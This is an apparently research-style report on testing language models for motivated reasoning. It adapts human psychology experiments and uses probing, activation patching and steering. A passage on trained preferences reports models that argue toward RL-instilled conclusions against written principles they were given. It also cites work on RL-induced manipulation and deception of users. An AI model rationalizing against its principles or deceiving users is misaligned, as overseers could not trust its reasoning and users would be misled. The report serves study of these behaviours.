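# Adapting experiments on human motivated reasoning to probe, patch and steer language models

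## What motivated reasoning is and what can be measured inside a model

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which wanting a conclusion changes how someone weighs the evidence or what they end up believing. Suppose a woman who drinks coffee all day reads an article claiming that caffeine is a health risk for women, and decides that the research behind it is weak. Her colleague, who rarely drinks coffee, finds the same article persuasive. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) describes an experiment she published in 1987 that tested roughly this case. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found such an article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such gap, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious.

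The men serve as a control for prior beliefs. Heavy coffee drinkers may have already thought coffee was harmless, which could explain their doubts without motivated reasoning. Men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, but an article about women's health did not threaten them.

In experiments on motivated reasoning, researchers hold the evidence fixed, change what a person wants to be true, and measure how the person's beliefs change. With human subjects, they mostly see only the answers. They can do the same experiment with a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also read and overwrite the numbers it computes while producing an answer. How useful this access is depends on what counts as motivated reasoning.

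### Accuracy goals, directional goals and the need for a justification

Kunda defines motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task. She distinguishes accuracy goals, where someone wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone wants a particular answer, such as that a coffee habit is safe.

Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one conclusion more attractive. For example, they might tell people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People then tend to put in more effort and rely less on first impressions and stereotypes. The extra effort does not always improve their answers. In one study Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify themselves let irrelevant information sway their predictions more than others did. In Philip Tetlock's experiments,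 telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

In Kunda's account, people with directional goals cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can build one. This constraint is the part of her account that matters most for designing an experiment. The bias comes from how people search memory. They look for facts and rules that would support the desired conclusion, and they don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. In one study she cites, mostly extraverted participants came to believe that introversion helps academic success. They then rated themselves as less extraverted than other participants rated themselves, but still as extraverts.

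The effect to look for is therefore a limited shift. A wish should have the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous, so an experiment that uses only overwhelming evidence could miss a real effect. Kunda leaves open "the thorny issue of just how such motives are represented," but experimenters can investigate that question in a model.

### Confirmation bias, lying and deference

Several other things produce the same outward pattern as motivated reasoning. Confirmation bias is the hardest to distinguish from it, because it also makes people favor what they already think. Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015), in *Motivated explanation*, point out that people look for confirmation even of hypotheses they have no commitment to. They reserve directional motivation for "my-side" bias, where a person is already committed to an explanation or prefers it. Measurement requires a sharper distinction.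 Confirmation bias comes from the prior, meaning how probable a person thought the claim was before the new evidence arrived, whereas motivated reasoning comes from what the person wants to be true.

A little arithmetic shows why the prior needs so much attention. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of a claim, and on this scale Bayes' rule is an addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

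The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the ratio is 3, a reader who starts at 50% should end at 75%, and a reader who starts at 20% should end at about 43%. They still disagree, but both have updated correctly, by the same 1.10 in log-odds. A third reader who starts at 50% and stops at 60% has moved by only 0.41, or 37% of what Bayes' rule requires. This fraction is called the evidence weight, and a wish might change it.

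A person can give evidence a low weight without motivated reasoning. Someone who fails an intelligence test and then doubts the test may have good independent reasons to think they are intelligent, as Kunda concedes about studies of this type. An experiment therefore has to hold fixed prior beliefs about how reliable the evidence is, as well as prior beliefs about the claim.

A liar changes what they say without changing what they believe. We can't distinguish lying from self-deception by the quality of the argument because, as Patterson and colleagues remark, appearing objective is as useful to a deliberate deceiver as to someone who is self-deceived. In a model, the corresponding distinction is between what the model internally represents as true and the report stage, the late part of the computation that determines what it says.

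Deference also differs from motivated reasoning. A person who changes their mind about caffeine on a doctor's word does so because they treat the doctor as a source of evidence, and they may have hoped for the opposite conclusion. Work on language models often conflates the two. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on models that judge the work of AI agents, puts both under a single heading that covers sycophancy (favoring a position someone has stated over the truth), giving way to confident challengers, and rationalizing a conclusion already settled on.

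The rest of this report treats reasoning as motivated when a belief, or the weight given to evidence, changes with how desirable the conclusion is while the evidence and the prior stay fixed. The experimenter has to set the desirability independently of the belief. Otherwise the claim is circular in the way the legal scholar Dan Kahan warns about in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*: the only evidence that someone believes a thing because it is useful is that believing it would be useful.

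### Three uses of the term in work on language models

Researchers who study language models apply the term to three different things, and none of them passes this test automatically.

One is the defense of a hinted answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favors one option, and they label a response motivated when the answer switches to the hinted option. They focus on the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which may argue for that option as if the hint had played no part. "Rationalization" is a fair word for this, but nothing in the setup makes the hinted option desirable, and a hint that cites an expert is itself evidence. The comparison therefore changes the evidence and holds the wish fixed, the reverse of what the working test requires.

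Other researchers use "motivated reasoning" to mean the defense of a trained preference. Reinforcement learning, which makes some outputs more likely by rewarding them, can leave a model with a lasting preference for, say, the riskier of two options. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, then give such a model written principles that demand the opposite. They call its reasoning motivated when it works toward a desired outcome, playing up the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against. They borrow the idea from Kunda, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already used the phrase "RL-induced motivated reasoning" with reference to her. Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, since a chain of thought can be a completely faithful record of how the model reached its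 answer and still be motivated, if the process it records was motivated.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, define motivated reasoning more loosely, as arguing toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. This definition is too broad for the working test because a strong prior is also an inclination. Studies of trained preferences do include something that could serve as a motive, but they tend to lack a belief to measure. The model is usually defending the conclusion that some action is fine or that a rule does not apply, and it is hard to say what probability an unbiased reasoner would have assigned to that conclusion.

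The remaining use concerns assigned identities. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, prompt models with legal roles such as judge, prosecutor or attorney and examine which facts and arguments the models include in their summaries of judicial decisions. Other studies assign a political affiliation or a gender. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, leave identities out of their main experiment to isolate the motivational cues, and they keep Kunda's distinction between accuracy and directional goals. Their caution seems right, because an identity brings prior beliefs as well as wishes, and a model in the role of a prosecutor may simply be predicting what prosecutors write.

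One could reply that people do much the same. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model human action as pattern completion, in which a person in effect answers what someone like them does in a situation like this one. Their theory does not require a separately specified reward or preference to drive this process. If that is correct, playing a role is not enough to disqualify a model. The experiment would still not separate the prior from the wish, but a better design could fix that.

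### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the passage through one layer as:

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + feedforward(x(l) + attention(x(l)))

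Here x(l) is the state on entering layer l. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, while the feed-forward part works on each token separately. The plus signs show that each layer adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose vocabulary is still in use, describes the residual stream as a communication channel, in which each layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The model then adds a token to the text and repeats the process.

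Each run of the model produces a vector for each layer at each token. These vectors are called activations, and h stands for any one of them. h may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Mirtaheri and Belkin index activations by layer and token position, with position zero just before the model writes any reasoning, so an experimenter can examine the model's state before there is a justification to read.

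In models of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a prompt presents the evidence before saying which conclusion would be welcome, the activations at the evidence tokens are the same whichever conclusion that is. If the prompt states the wish first, those activations can differ. In either order, tokens that come after both the wish and the evidence can draw on both. A proposed model version of Tetlock's timing comparison would put the wish before the evidence in one condition and after it in the other, and the experimenter would know exactly which activations the wish could have affected.

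### Probing, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to read a property from activations. The linear version is:

P(property | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b on labeled examples, such as statements marked true or false. The sum w·h + b is in log-odds, which is convenient for measuring updates. However, these are the probe's log-odds for its label and may not match the model's own confidence.

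If a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, a simple formula can extract the information from h. This is only a correlation, because the model may never use the information, or the probe may be detecting something that accompanies the property, such as the words in the prompt that state the wish. Finding a preference with a probe would therefore not show that the preference had affected any judgment. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) fits linear probes at each layer to detect hazards, and its subtitle reports near-perfect internal representations alongside a failure to correct the model's errors.

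Activation patching tests for an effect. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance the same caffeine article with opposite statements of which conclusion would be welcome. During the second run, the experimenter replaces the activation at a chosen layer and token with the one from the first run:

h(second run) ← h(first run)

The second run then continues from the altered value. If its answer moves toward the first run's answer, that location carries something that contributes to the difference between them. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes repeating this at every layer and measuring the gap between logits, so that researchers can also detect partial effects.

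Patching shows where a difference passes through the model, but much less about what that difference is. Patching the last token at the final layer gives a trivial result, because that vector determines the next token, so copying it copies the answer. A patch there cannot distinguish a changed belief from a changed report. Patches at locations nearer the evidence are more informative. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), results also depend on the choice of prompts, how the prompts differ, the size of the patched region and how the output is measured. For example, if the two caffeine prompts also differ in how trustworthy they make the article sound, the patch will carry that difference across as well.

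Steering needs no second run at the time of the test. The experimenter adds a direction v to the activations while the model is working:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. A common way to compute the steering vector v is to average the activations under each of two contrasting conditions and subtract one average from the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents steering as one of the most direct ways to find out whether a feature influences the output or only accompanies it. Steering relies on the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in activation space.

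A successful result shows that steering along v is enough to change the output, but not that the model relies on v when it isn't being steered. A large α can also push activations into a range that never occurs in normal use. Random directions of the same length, tried at several strengths, are a sensible control. In experiments on motivated reasoning specifically, a direction that makes the model more likely to say yes to anything will change its verdict on the caffeine article without changing how it weighs the article. To tell these effects apart, the experimenter has to steer the model both with and without the article and check whether v changes how much the article shifts the log-odds.

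## Same evidence, different wishes: the basic contrast between conditions

The most direct way to vary a wish is to show everyone the same evidence and change what it would mean for them. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez did this in 1992. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that a test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. Each participant then put a drop of saliva on the strip and waited. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group, who were hoping for green, waited longer before they accepted the result.

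This is a condition contrast, a comparison of two conditions that differ in only one factor. Here the factor is what the color means, and the measure is how long people keep looking. A version for language models has only been proposed so far. It would use a model that works as an agent and can rerun a test any number of times. The experimenter would count its reruns after a welcome first result and after an unwelcome one.

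### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) applied the contrast to politics in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, using an arithmetic problem. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment on a skin cream. The table had one row for patients who used the cream and one for patients who didn't, with columns for rashes that got better and rashes that got worse. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

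To see why this is hard, suppose that 200 of the patients who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 100 of the patients without it got better and 25 got worse. The cream looks effective if you compare the 200 with the 100 cream users who got worse, or with the 100 patients who got better without it. The correct comparison is between rates, and only 67% of the cream users got better, against 80% of the others. Kahan and colleagues chose their own numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

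They made three more versions from the same numbers. In one, they swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. In the other two, they replaced the cream with a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the rashes with crime in cities with and without a ban, using one order of the headings in each version. Each participant saw one version and also took a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it.

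Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. In the skin-cream versions, 75% of those at or above the 90th percentile for numeracy got it right, and politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun versions, only 57% of participants at that level got it right. Highly numerate participants were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For participants with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

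In an earlier working paper, also titled *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues reported a regression in which the effect of politics reversed with the table's result. For a participant of average numeracy, being one standard deviation further to the right politically lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.64 when the table showed that bans reduced crime, and raised them by 0.64 when it showed the opposite. In the skin-cream versions, the same political difference changed the log-odds by less than 0.1.

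The study became famous for the claim that the gap grows with numeracy, and this claim has not held up well. The original estimate of the growth was 20 points, plus or minus 16. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) had high statistical power and did not reproduce this growth. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other teams who failed to find effects of this kind, including Stagnaro and colleagues in 2023, who had taken complaints about earlier replications into account. Those complaints go back to at least 2017, when guest writers for the Cultural Cognition Project questioned in *Key Insight* whether an early failure, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication. Given this record, I would not expect more capable models to show a wider gap.

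### How a reader with no wish could show the same gap

Liberals and conservatives disagreed about gun bans before they saw the table, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, object that experiments like this one vary people's prior beliefs along with their political identity. Someone unsure of their arithmetic can reasonably take a surprising answer as a sign of a mistake and check it again. They will then correct more of the errors that clash with their prior beliefs, whatever they want to be true. The skin-cream versions don't solve this, because replacing the cream with a gun ban introduces both a wish and a strong prior.

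The same objection applies to the saliva test. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that she has the deficiency. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that the test is faulty, in which case its result is a coin toss, and that a working test is always right. If the result is that she is ill, she should conclude:

P(faulty | ill) = (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 53%

If the result says she is healthy, the 0.05 at the end becomes 0.95, and the probability of a faulty test is only 5.5%. She should therefore doubt the bad result about ten times as much as the good one, regardless of what she wants. Waiting is also an action, so even with unbiased beliefs, she might sensibly want to be surer before acting on a serious diagnosis.

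Psychologists have not always distinguished prior beliefs from wishes. Edwards and Smith (1996) cite Ditto and Lopez among researchers who proposed that people scrutinize arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, define motivated reasoning as crediting or discrediting information to reinforce existing beliefs. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty a news article about an invented brain-scan study, which either did or did not suggest that executions deter crime. Both sides rated the science more highly when they agreed with the result. But a supporter with good reasons to expect deterrence would have given the same ratings even without wanting it to be true.

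### Thaler's uninformative message

An experimenter could measure people's priors and adjust for them statistically, but measurement error would leave some of the priors' influence in the results. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) instead uses a task in which a Bayesian has nothing to learn, so any change in belief needs another explanation.

Participants first guess the answer to a numerical question. For example, they learn that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, and guess what it was in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Thaler asks for the median of their beliefs, the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. The payment rule encourages this by deducting one point for each unit of error. Raising the guess by one unit gains a point if the answer is higher and loses one if it is lower, so the best guess is the one where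 both are equally likely.

A computer then picks one of two sources at random. True News always sends a correct message and Fake News always sends a false one, and participants don't know which source they have:

| Source | Answer is above the participant's median | Answer is below the participant's median |
|---|---|---|
| True News | "greater than" | "less than" |
| Fake News | "less than" | "greater than" |

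Finally, participants state the probability that their message came from True News.

Let p be the probability of True News before the message arrives, θ the true answer, and μ the participant's median. True News sends "greater than" when θ > μ, and Fake News sends it when θ < μ. Bayes' rule therefore gives:

log-odds(True | "greater than") = log-odds(p) + log[P(θ > μ) / P(θ < μ)]

Because μ is the median, both probabilities are 1/2, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and the answer is log-odds(p). A "less than" message gives the same result. A Republican might have a median of 70 and a Democrat a median of 45, but each reads a message about their own median, so neither should trust "greater than" more than "less than".

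Thaler adds a term for the wish:

log-odds(True | x) = log-odds(p) + log[P(x | True) / P(x | Fake)] + φ[m(True, x) − m(Fake, x)]

Here x is the message, m is how attractive a belief would be, and φ is how susceptible the person is to that attractiveness. For someone who would like the answer to be high, "greater than" is more attractive if it comes from True News, so the last bracket equals some positive value d. For "less than", the bracket equals −d. The middle term is zero in both cases, so the two assessments differ by 2φd in log-odds.

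The design also prevents some biases unrelated to wishes from creating a gap. Underreacting to all evidence shrinks the middle term, which is already zero. Clinging to the prior, or neglecting it, changes the log-odds(p) term by the same amount for both messages.

Thaler found a gap anyway. After excluding people who failed attention checks or preferred neither party, he had 897 participants and 7,902 judgments on nine political topics. On average, participants rated messages that favored their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, and ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between. Around the average assessment of 57%, this gap is about 0.37 in log-odds, or a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.45. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

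The gap measures the product of φ and d, so a weak wish in a susceptible person looks the same as a strong wish in a resistant one. The gap is also very sensitive to errors in the median. If someone's stated median is really their 45th percentile, they think the answer has a 55% chance of being higher. Even with no wish, a Bayesian would then give "greater than" a 55% chance of being true and "less than" a 45% chance when p is 1/2. This ten-point gap is larger than the one Thaler found.

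Strategic misreporting could explain Thaler's result only if people systematically misstated their medians in the direction opposite to their party. There is no sign of this. In the first round they didn't yet know that they would be judging messages, and their guesses scored about as well as later ones (76.2 points against 75.9). Thaler acknowledges that people might instead think harder about the question once they reach the second page, and drift toward their party's answer. Participants spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones, but this doesn't rule out such a drift, because it could follow either message.

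### Finding a model's median

Running Thaler's design on a language model is a proposal, and the hard part would be finding the median. One could ask for it directly, or sample many guesses and take the middle one. A more precise method is to ask yes-or-no questions about a threshold t and read the probabilities of the two answers from the model's logits:

q(t) = ½ [P(yes | "Is the answer greater than t?") + P(no | "Is the answer less than t?")]

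The two wordings guard against a general tendency to say yes. If that tendency adds b to the probability of every "yes", it raises the first probability by b and lowers the second by b, so the average is unchanged. The median is the value of t at which q(t) is 1/2. The experimenter can find it by repeatedly halving the range, which takes seven steps to go from 128 to 1. If q at the chosen threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51, a Bayesian model that starts at p = 1/2 would show a gap of at most two points. A later section covers whether these probabilities reflect what the model internally represents as true.

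The experimenter should measure the median with the wish already in the prompt, separately for each wish. If a model gives higher estimates when a high answer would be welcome, a threshold from a neutral prompt will no longer be its median, and the message will carry information again. The model also has to be uncertain about the answer. A model that has memorized the exact murder rate puts nearly all its probability on one number, so no threshold splits that probability in half. Questions about invented quantities with partial evidence, or about events after the model's training data ends, would avoid this problem.

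### Three experiments on language models

Researchers have already run looser versions of these contrasts on models, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

Pate and colleagues repeated four political studies, which had 8,558 human participants in total, on seven models without assigned personas. In one study, people read about a 2007 energy law. The original researchers told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which set a directional goal, and told others that they would have to justify their opinion, which is the usual accuracy cue. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same materials and compared the average answer in each condition with the human average. In the energy study, two models, o3-mini and Mistral 8x7B, had significant positive correlations with people (0.58 and 0.56), but neither correlation remained significant after a correction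 for multiple tests. No model had a significant positive correlation in the other three studies. Pate and colleagues conclude that models without personas do not mimic human motivated reasoning.

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about models with personas. They assigned eight political and demographic personas to eight models and gave them two tasks from human studies, one of which was to evaluate numerical evidence on gun control. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate it correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. On the other task, telling true headlines from false ones, personas reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

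The headline result has a simpler explanation, which is that personas can make models worse at reasoning in general. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), which tested models that are now old, reports that a physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than an able-bodied one on reasoning tasks where disability was irrelevant. A general decline in reasoning can't explain why a persona does better when the answer suits it, but the prior beliefs that come with a political persona can.

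*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) came closest to holding the prior fixed, because the prompt stated the probability. A model might read that a team has a 50% chance of winning, based on 100 simulations, and then give its own estimate. The researchers varied the stated probability (25%, 50% or 75%), the number of simulations (100 or 10,000), and the desirability of the outcome (five levels). The four settings were drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, football, and quidditch (the fictional sport from Harry Potter). The researchers also varied whether the model played no role, imagined itself in the situation, or played a named character.

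Two of the four models tested in this experiment showed clear wishful thinking, but only in sports and only when they played a character. When the stated probability was 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the football team a 66.5% chance if a win was highly desirable and 40% if it was highly undesirable. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33% in quidditch. Gemini Flash 2.0 raised its estimate for a highly desirable football win but did not lower it for a highly undesirable one. None of the models showed the bias with the urn. The number of simulations made no difference, although wishes should affect answers more when the estimate is less precise. DeepSeek V3 seems to have made a different kind of error when the stated probability was 75% and the outcome undesirable. Its average answer was 26%, so close to 25% that it may have been giving the chance of the opposite outcome.

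In a second experiment, they used the urn again with six other models, including several that reason at length before answering. They told the character to take human biases into account and let emotions guide it, and added that it felt "really hopeful about the outcome." Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated a 61.5% chance of a highly desirable draw and a 38.5% chance of a highly undesirable one. Claude Opus 3 gave 65.7% and 35.5%. But these two models and GPT-4.5 also raised their estimates when nothing was at stake. A wish can't explain that, so the models were acting out hopefulness.

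Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each team varied and measured. A cue about party loyalty can only motivate a reasoner who has a party, so Pate and colleagues' null result is weak evidence about whether a model with a wish would reason differently. They also measured support for policies, which has no correct value, and tested whether the models' pattern resembled the human one. A model with strong wishes that differ from people's would also fail that test. Dash and colleagues gave the models a party, but the party's prior beliefs came with it, and the "up to" figures they report are their largest effects, which may be far from typical. Yongsatianchot and Marsella could compare responses with a correct answer, and they found little bias until they described a character who would be biased. Together, the three studies fit a simple account in which models produce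 the human pattern when the prompt describes someone who would show it, and none of them shows that a wish changed how a model weighed evidence.

### Recall, acting and counting participants

A model may also reproduce a human result because its training data described it. Descriptions of Kahan's experiment are easy to find online, and Pate and colleagues note that their four studies date from 2013 to 2016, so the policies may also have been in the models' training data. Swapping the column headings exposes a model that has memorized which answer goes with which numbers, since it will be wrong in one of the two versions, but not one that has learned that conservatives misread tables favoring gun bans. To test for that, the experimenter can use new numbers and a fictional dispute, with invented parties and an invented policy. If the gap is smaller than with the original wording, the reduction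 is a rough estimate of how much recall contributed.

Experiments that use personas need a control for acting, because a model can portray a biased football fan accurately without being biased. The experimenter can ask the model, with no persona, to predict what such a fan would say. They can also keep the persona and the stakes but ask for the most accurate forecast the model can give. If the prediction matches the answer the model gave as the fan, and the bias disappears from the forecast, acting is the better explanation. A bias that remains in the forecast would be more interesting, though the model's answers alone can't show whether role-play changes what it internally represents as true. The experimenter should also compare personas with opposite wishes, so that any general loss of reasoning ability affects both equally.

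Asking one model the same question a thousand times gives repeated draws from a single distribution, unlike asking a thousand people, who differ in their knowledge, habits and wishes. Yongsatianchot and Marsella ran each condition ten times, and in one of them DeepSeek V3's 95% confidence interval was 40.0 to 40.0 because it gave the same answer every time. That interval doesn't show whether a different scenario would produce the same result. Pate and colleagues set the number of answers per condition in proportion to the number of people in the original studies, but the models' answers varied far less than people's did.

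What needs repeating is the scenario. If an experimenter tests k scenarios with n answers each, the standard error of the average effect is:

standard error = √(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

Here τ is how much the true effect varies between scenarios, and σ is how much the measured effect varies between repeated runs of the same scenario. Suppose τ is 8 points and σ is 5. With 4 scenarios and 10 runs each, the standard error is 4.1 points. Increasing the runs to 1,000 each only lowers it to 4.0, whereas using 40 scenarios with 10 runs each lowers it to 1.3. If the model answers without a chain of thought, the experimenter can read the probability of each answer from the logits and doesn't need repeated runs. The result still describes only one model, so a claim about models in general requires testing several and reporting each.

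Models have a large advantage as participants because they can be tested in both conditions with no memory of the other. Kahan's participants each saw one table, so his gap compares different people with different priors. With a model, the experimenter can run the same scenario twice in fresh contexts, change only the sentence that sets the wish, and subtract one answer from the other. This gives an effect for every scenario without order effects, and the model can't infer the experiment's purpose by comparing the versions.

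Using separate contexts would also help with the drift that Thaler could not fully exclude. The experimenter can measure the model's median in one context and its response to each of the two messages in its own context, allowing the same amount of reasoning in all three. If longer reasoning moves the model toward the welcome answer, the measured median will move too, so the message will stay uninformative.

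## What can play the part of a motive in a model

A sentence that makes one conclusion welcome can only motivate a reasoner who cares about what it promises. Ditto and Lopez's participants already wanted to be healthy, so the experimenters only had to decide which color meant good news. An experimenter working with a model has to find or create something that makes one answer preferable to another, and many people doubt that a model could contain such a thing. They usually doubt it because they think motivated reasoning protects how people feel or how they see themselves. Psychologists have tested this view by giving people another explanation for their feelings, or another reason to think well of themselves.

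### Blaming a pill

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an uncomfortable tension when their thoughts or actions contradict each other, and that they change their attitudes to relieve it. He called the tension cognitive dissonance. Psychologists often test the theory by asking people to write an essay against their own views. The experimenter reminds some participants that they are free to refuse, and instructs the others to write. The theory predicts that participants who felt free to refuse will shift their views further toward the essay's position, because they can't attribute writing it to the experimenter's orders.

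If tension causes the attitude change, people who have another explanation for the tension should not change their attitudes. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this on 77 male students in *Dissonance and the pill* (1974). The students took a pill in what they thought was a separate experiment. Some expected it to make them tense, some expected it to relax them, and the rest expected no side effects. Those who expected no side effects changed their attitudes more when they had a choice, as usual. Among those who expected tension, this difference almost disappeared. Among those who expected to relax, it grew, presumably because a student who felt tense after taking a pill he expected to relax him concluded that something else was bothering him a great deal.

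Cooper, Zanna and Taves followed this up in 1978 with real drugs, which they described to every participant as a placebo. *Dissonance Arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983) reports that an amphetamine increased attitude change among people who had a choice about writing the essay, and a sedative reduced it. People who took the amphetamine changed their attitudes even when they had little choice, so the drug could substitute for having a choice.

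Croyle and Cooper then measured arousal directly. They first tested their procedure on Princeton students who opposed a campus alcohol ban. Students who freely chose to list arguments for the ban moved 7.2 points toward it on a 31-point scale, compared with 2.5 points for students who had little choice. In a second experiment, they attached electrodes to a new group. The students who had a choice showed more spontaneous changes in skin conductance (8.1 on average, compared with 5.5), but their attitudes did not change. Croyle and Cooper suggest that these students blamed the recording equipment for their tension, much as students in the earlier study had blamed the pill. Recording a model's activations doesn't create this problem, because copying the numbers doesn't change the computation.

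These results look less secure than they did in 1983. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment based on Croyle and Cooper's first one, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Writing against one's own view shifted attitudes more than writing a neutral essay, but having a choice made no significant difference. Croyle and Cooper had ten people in each condition and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times the size typical in social psychology. Zanna and Cooper had about 13 per condition. Their pill removed a difference that Vaidis and colleagues could not find in thousands of people, so their result is only weak evidence that tension drives attitude change.

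It is also unclear whether the tension has to be unpleasant. *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* describes experiments in which people attributed their arousal to cartoons, pleasant pictures or comedy routines, which would be odd if they felt bad. Some psychologists therefore treat dissonance as neutral arousal that people only later interpret as good or bad.

### Protecting a self-image

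Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tried to weaken the motive in another way. They recruited students with strong views on the death penalty and gave each one an invented four-page scientific report that attacked those views. The reports for supporters and opponents described the same research methods but opposite findings. Before reading, half the students wrote about times when a trait they valued, such as their sense of humor, had made them feel good about themselves. The other half listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. The report was more persuasive to the students who had written about a valued trait. Cohen and colleagues argue that a belief about the death penalty can be part of someone's identity, and that people give it up more easily when they have just remembered other reasons to value themselves.

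This experiment avoids the problem that makes political contrasts hard to interpret. An essay about one's sense of humor contains no information about whether executions deter murder, and random assignment gives both groups the same priors on average. A Bayesian with no preference about the answer should therefore give the report the same weight after either essay. There is also evidence that the pleasant essay did more than put students in an agreeable mood. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, people who had completed a similar exercise became more critical of a debater on their own side of the abortion question, which general agreeableness would not explain.

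Sherman and Cohen (2002) reviewed this research and concluded that such exercises, known as self-affirmation, help people accept threatening information and even change their behavior. Patterson and colleagues connect self-affirmation with dissonance through an experiment by Steele and Liu, in which people did not adjust their attitudes if they had another way to restore their self-esteem.

Later work on politics has been much less encouraging. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, pooled studies by several independent teams to estimate how much more self-affirmation affected people whose political identity was at stake than it affected others. On outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was −0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.120 to 0.083. Many of the teams did not repeat Cohen and colleagues' test, because they presented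 no new evidence for people to resist, but results were similar in the experiments that did present some. Self-image may well affect how people reason, but psychologists have no dependable way to switch off its influence.

### The argument that a model has nothing at stake

Someone who accepts the traditional account of people could argue as follows:

1. Human motivated reasoning protects a feeling or a self-image.
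2. A language model has no feelings to protect and no self-image at stake.
3. Experiments on motivated reasoning therefore have nothing to manipulate in a model.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, accept much of this. They write that a model cannot experience the arousal and discomfort that accompany attitude change in people, and that it should make no difference whether a model chose a task or was ordered to do it. But when they ran the essay experiment on a model, they found that the choice did make a difference.

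A lack of feelings would not rule out motivated reasoning in models. Kunda counts any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. A roofer who will earn a commission if a roof needs replacing could see more damage than there is, even if he is calm and takes no pride in his work. To rule out motivated reasoning in models, one would have to show that only feelings and self-image can make a conclusion preferable.

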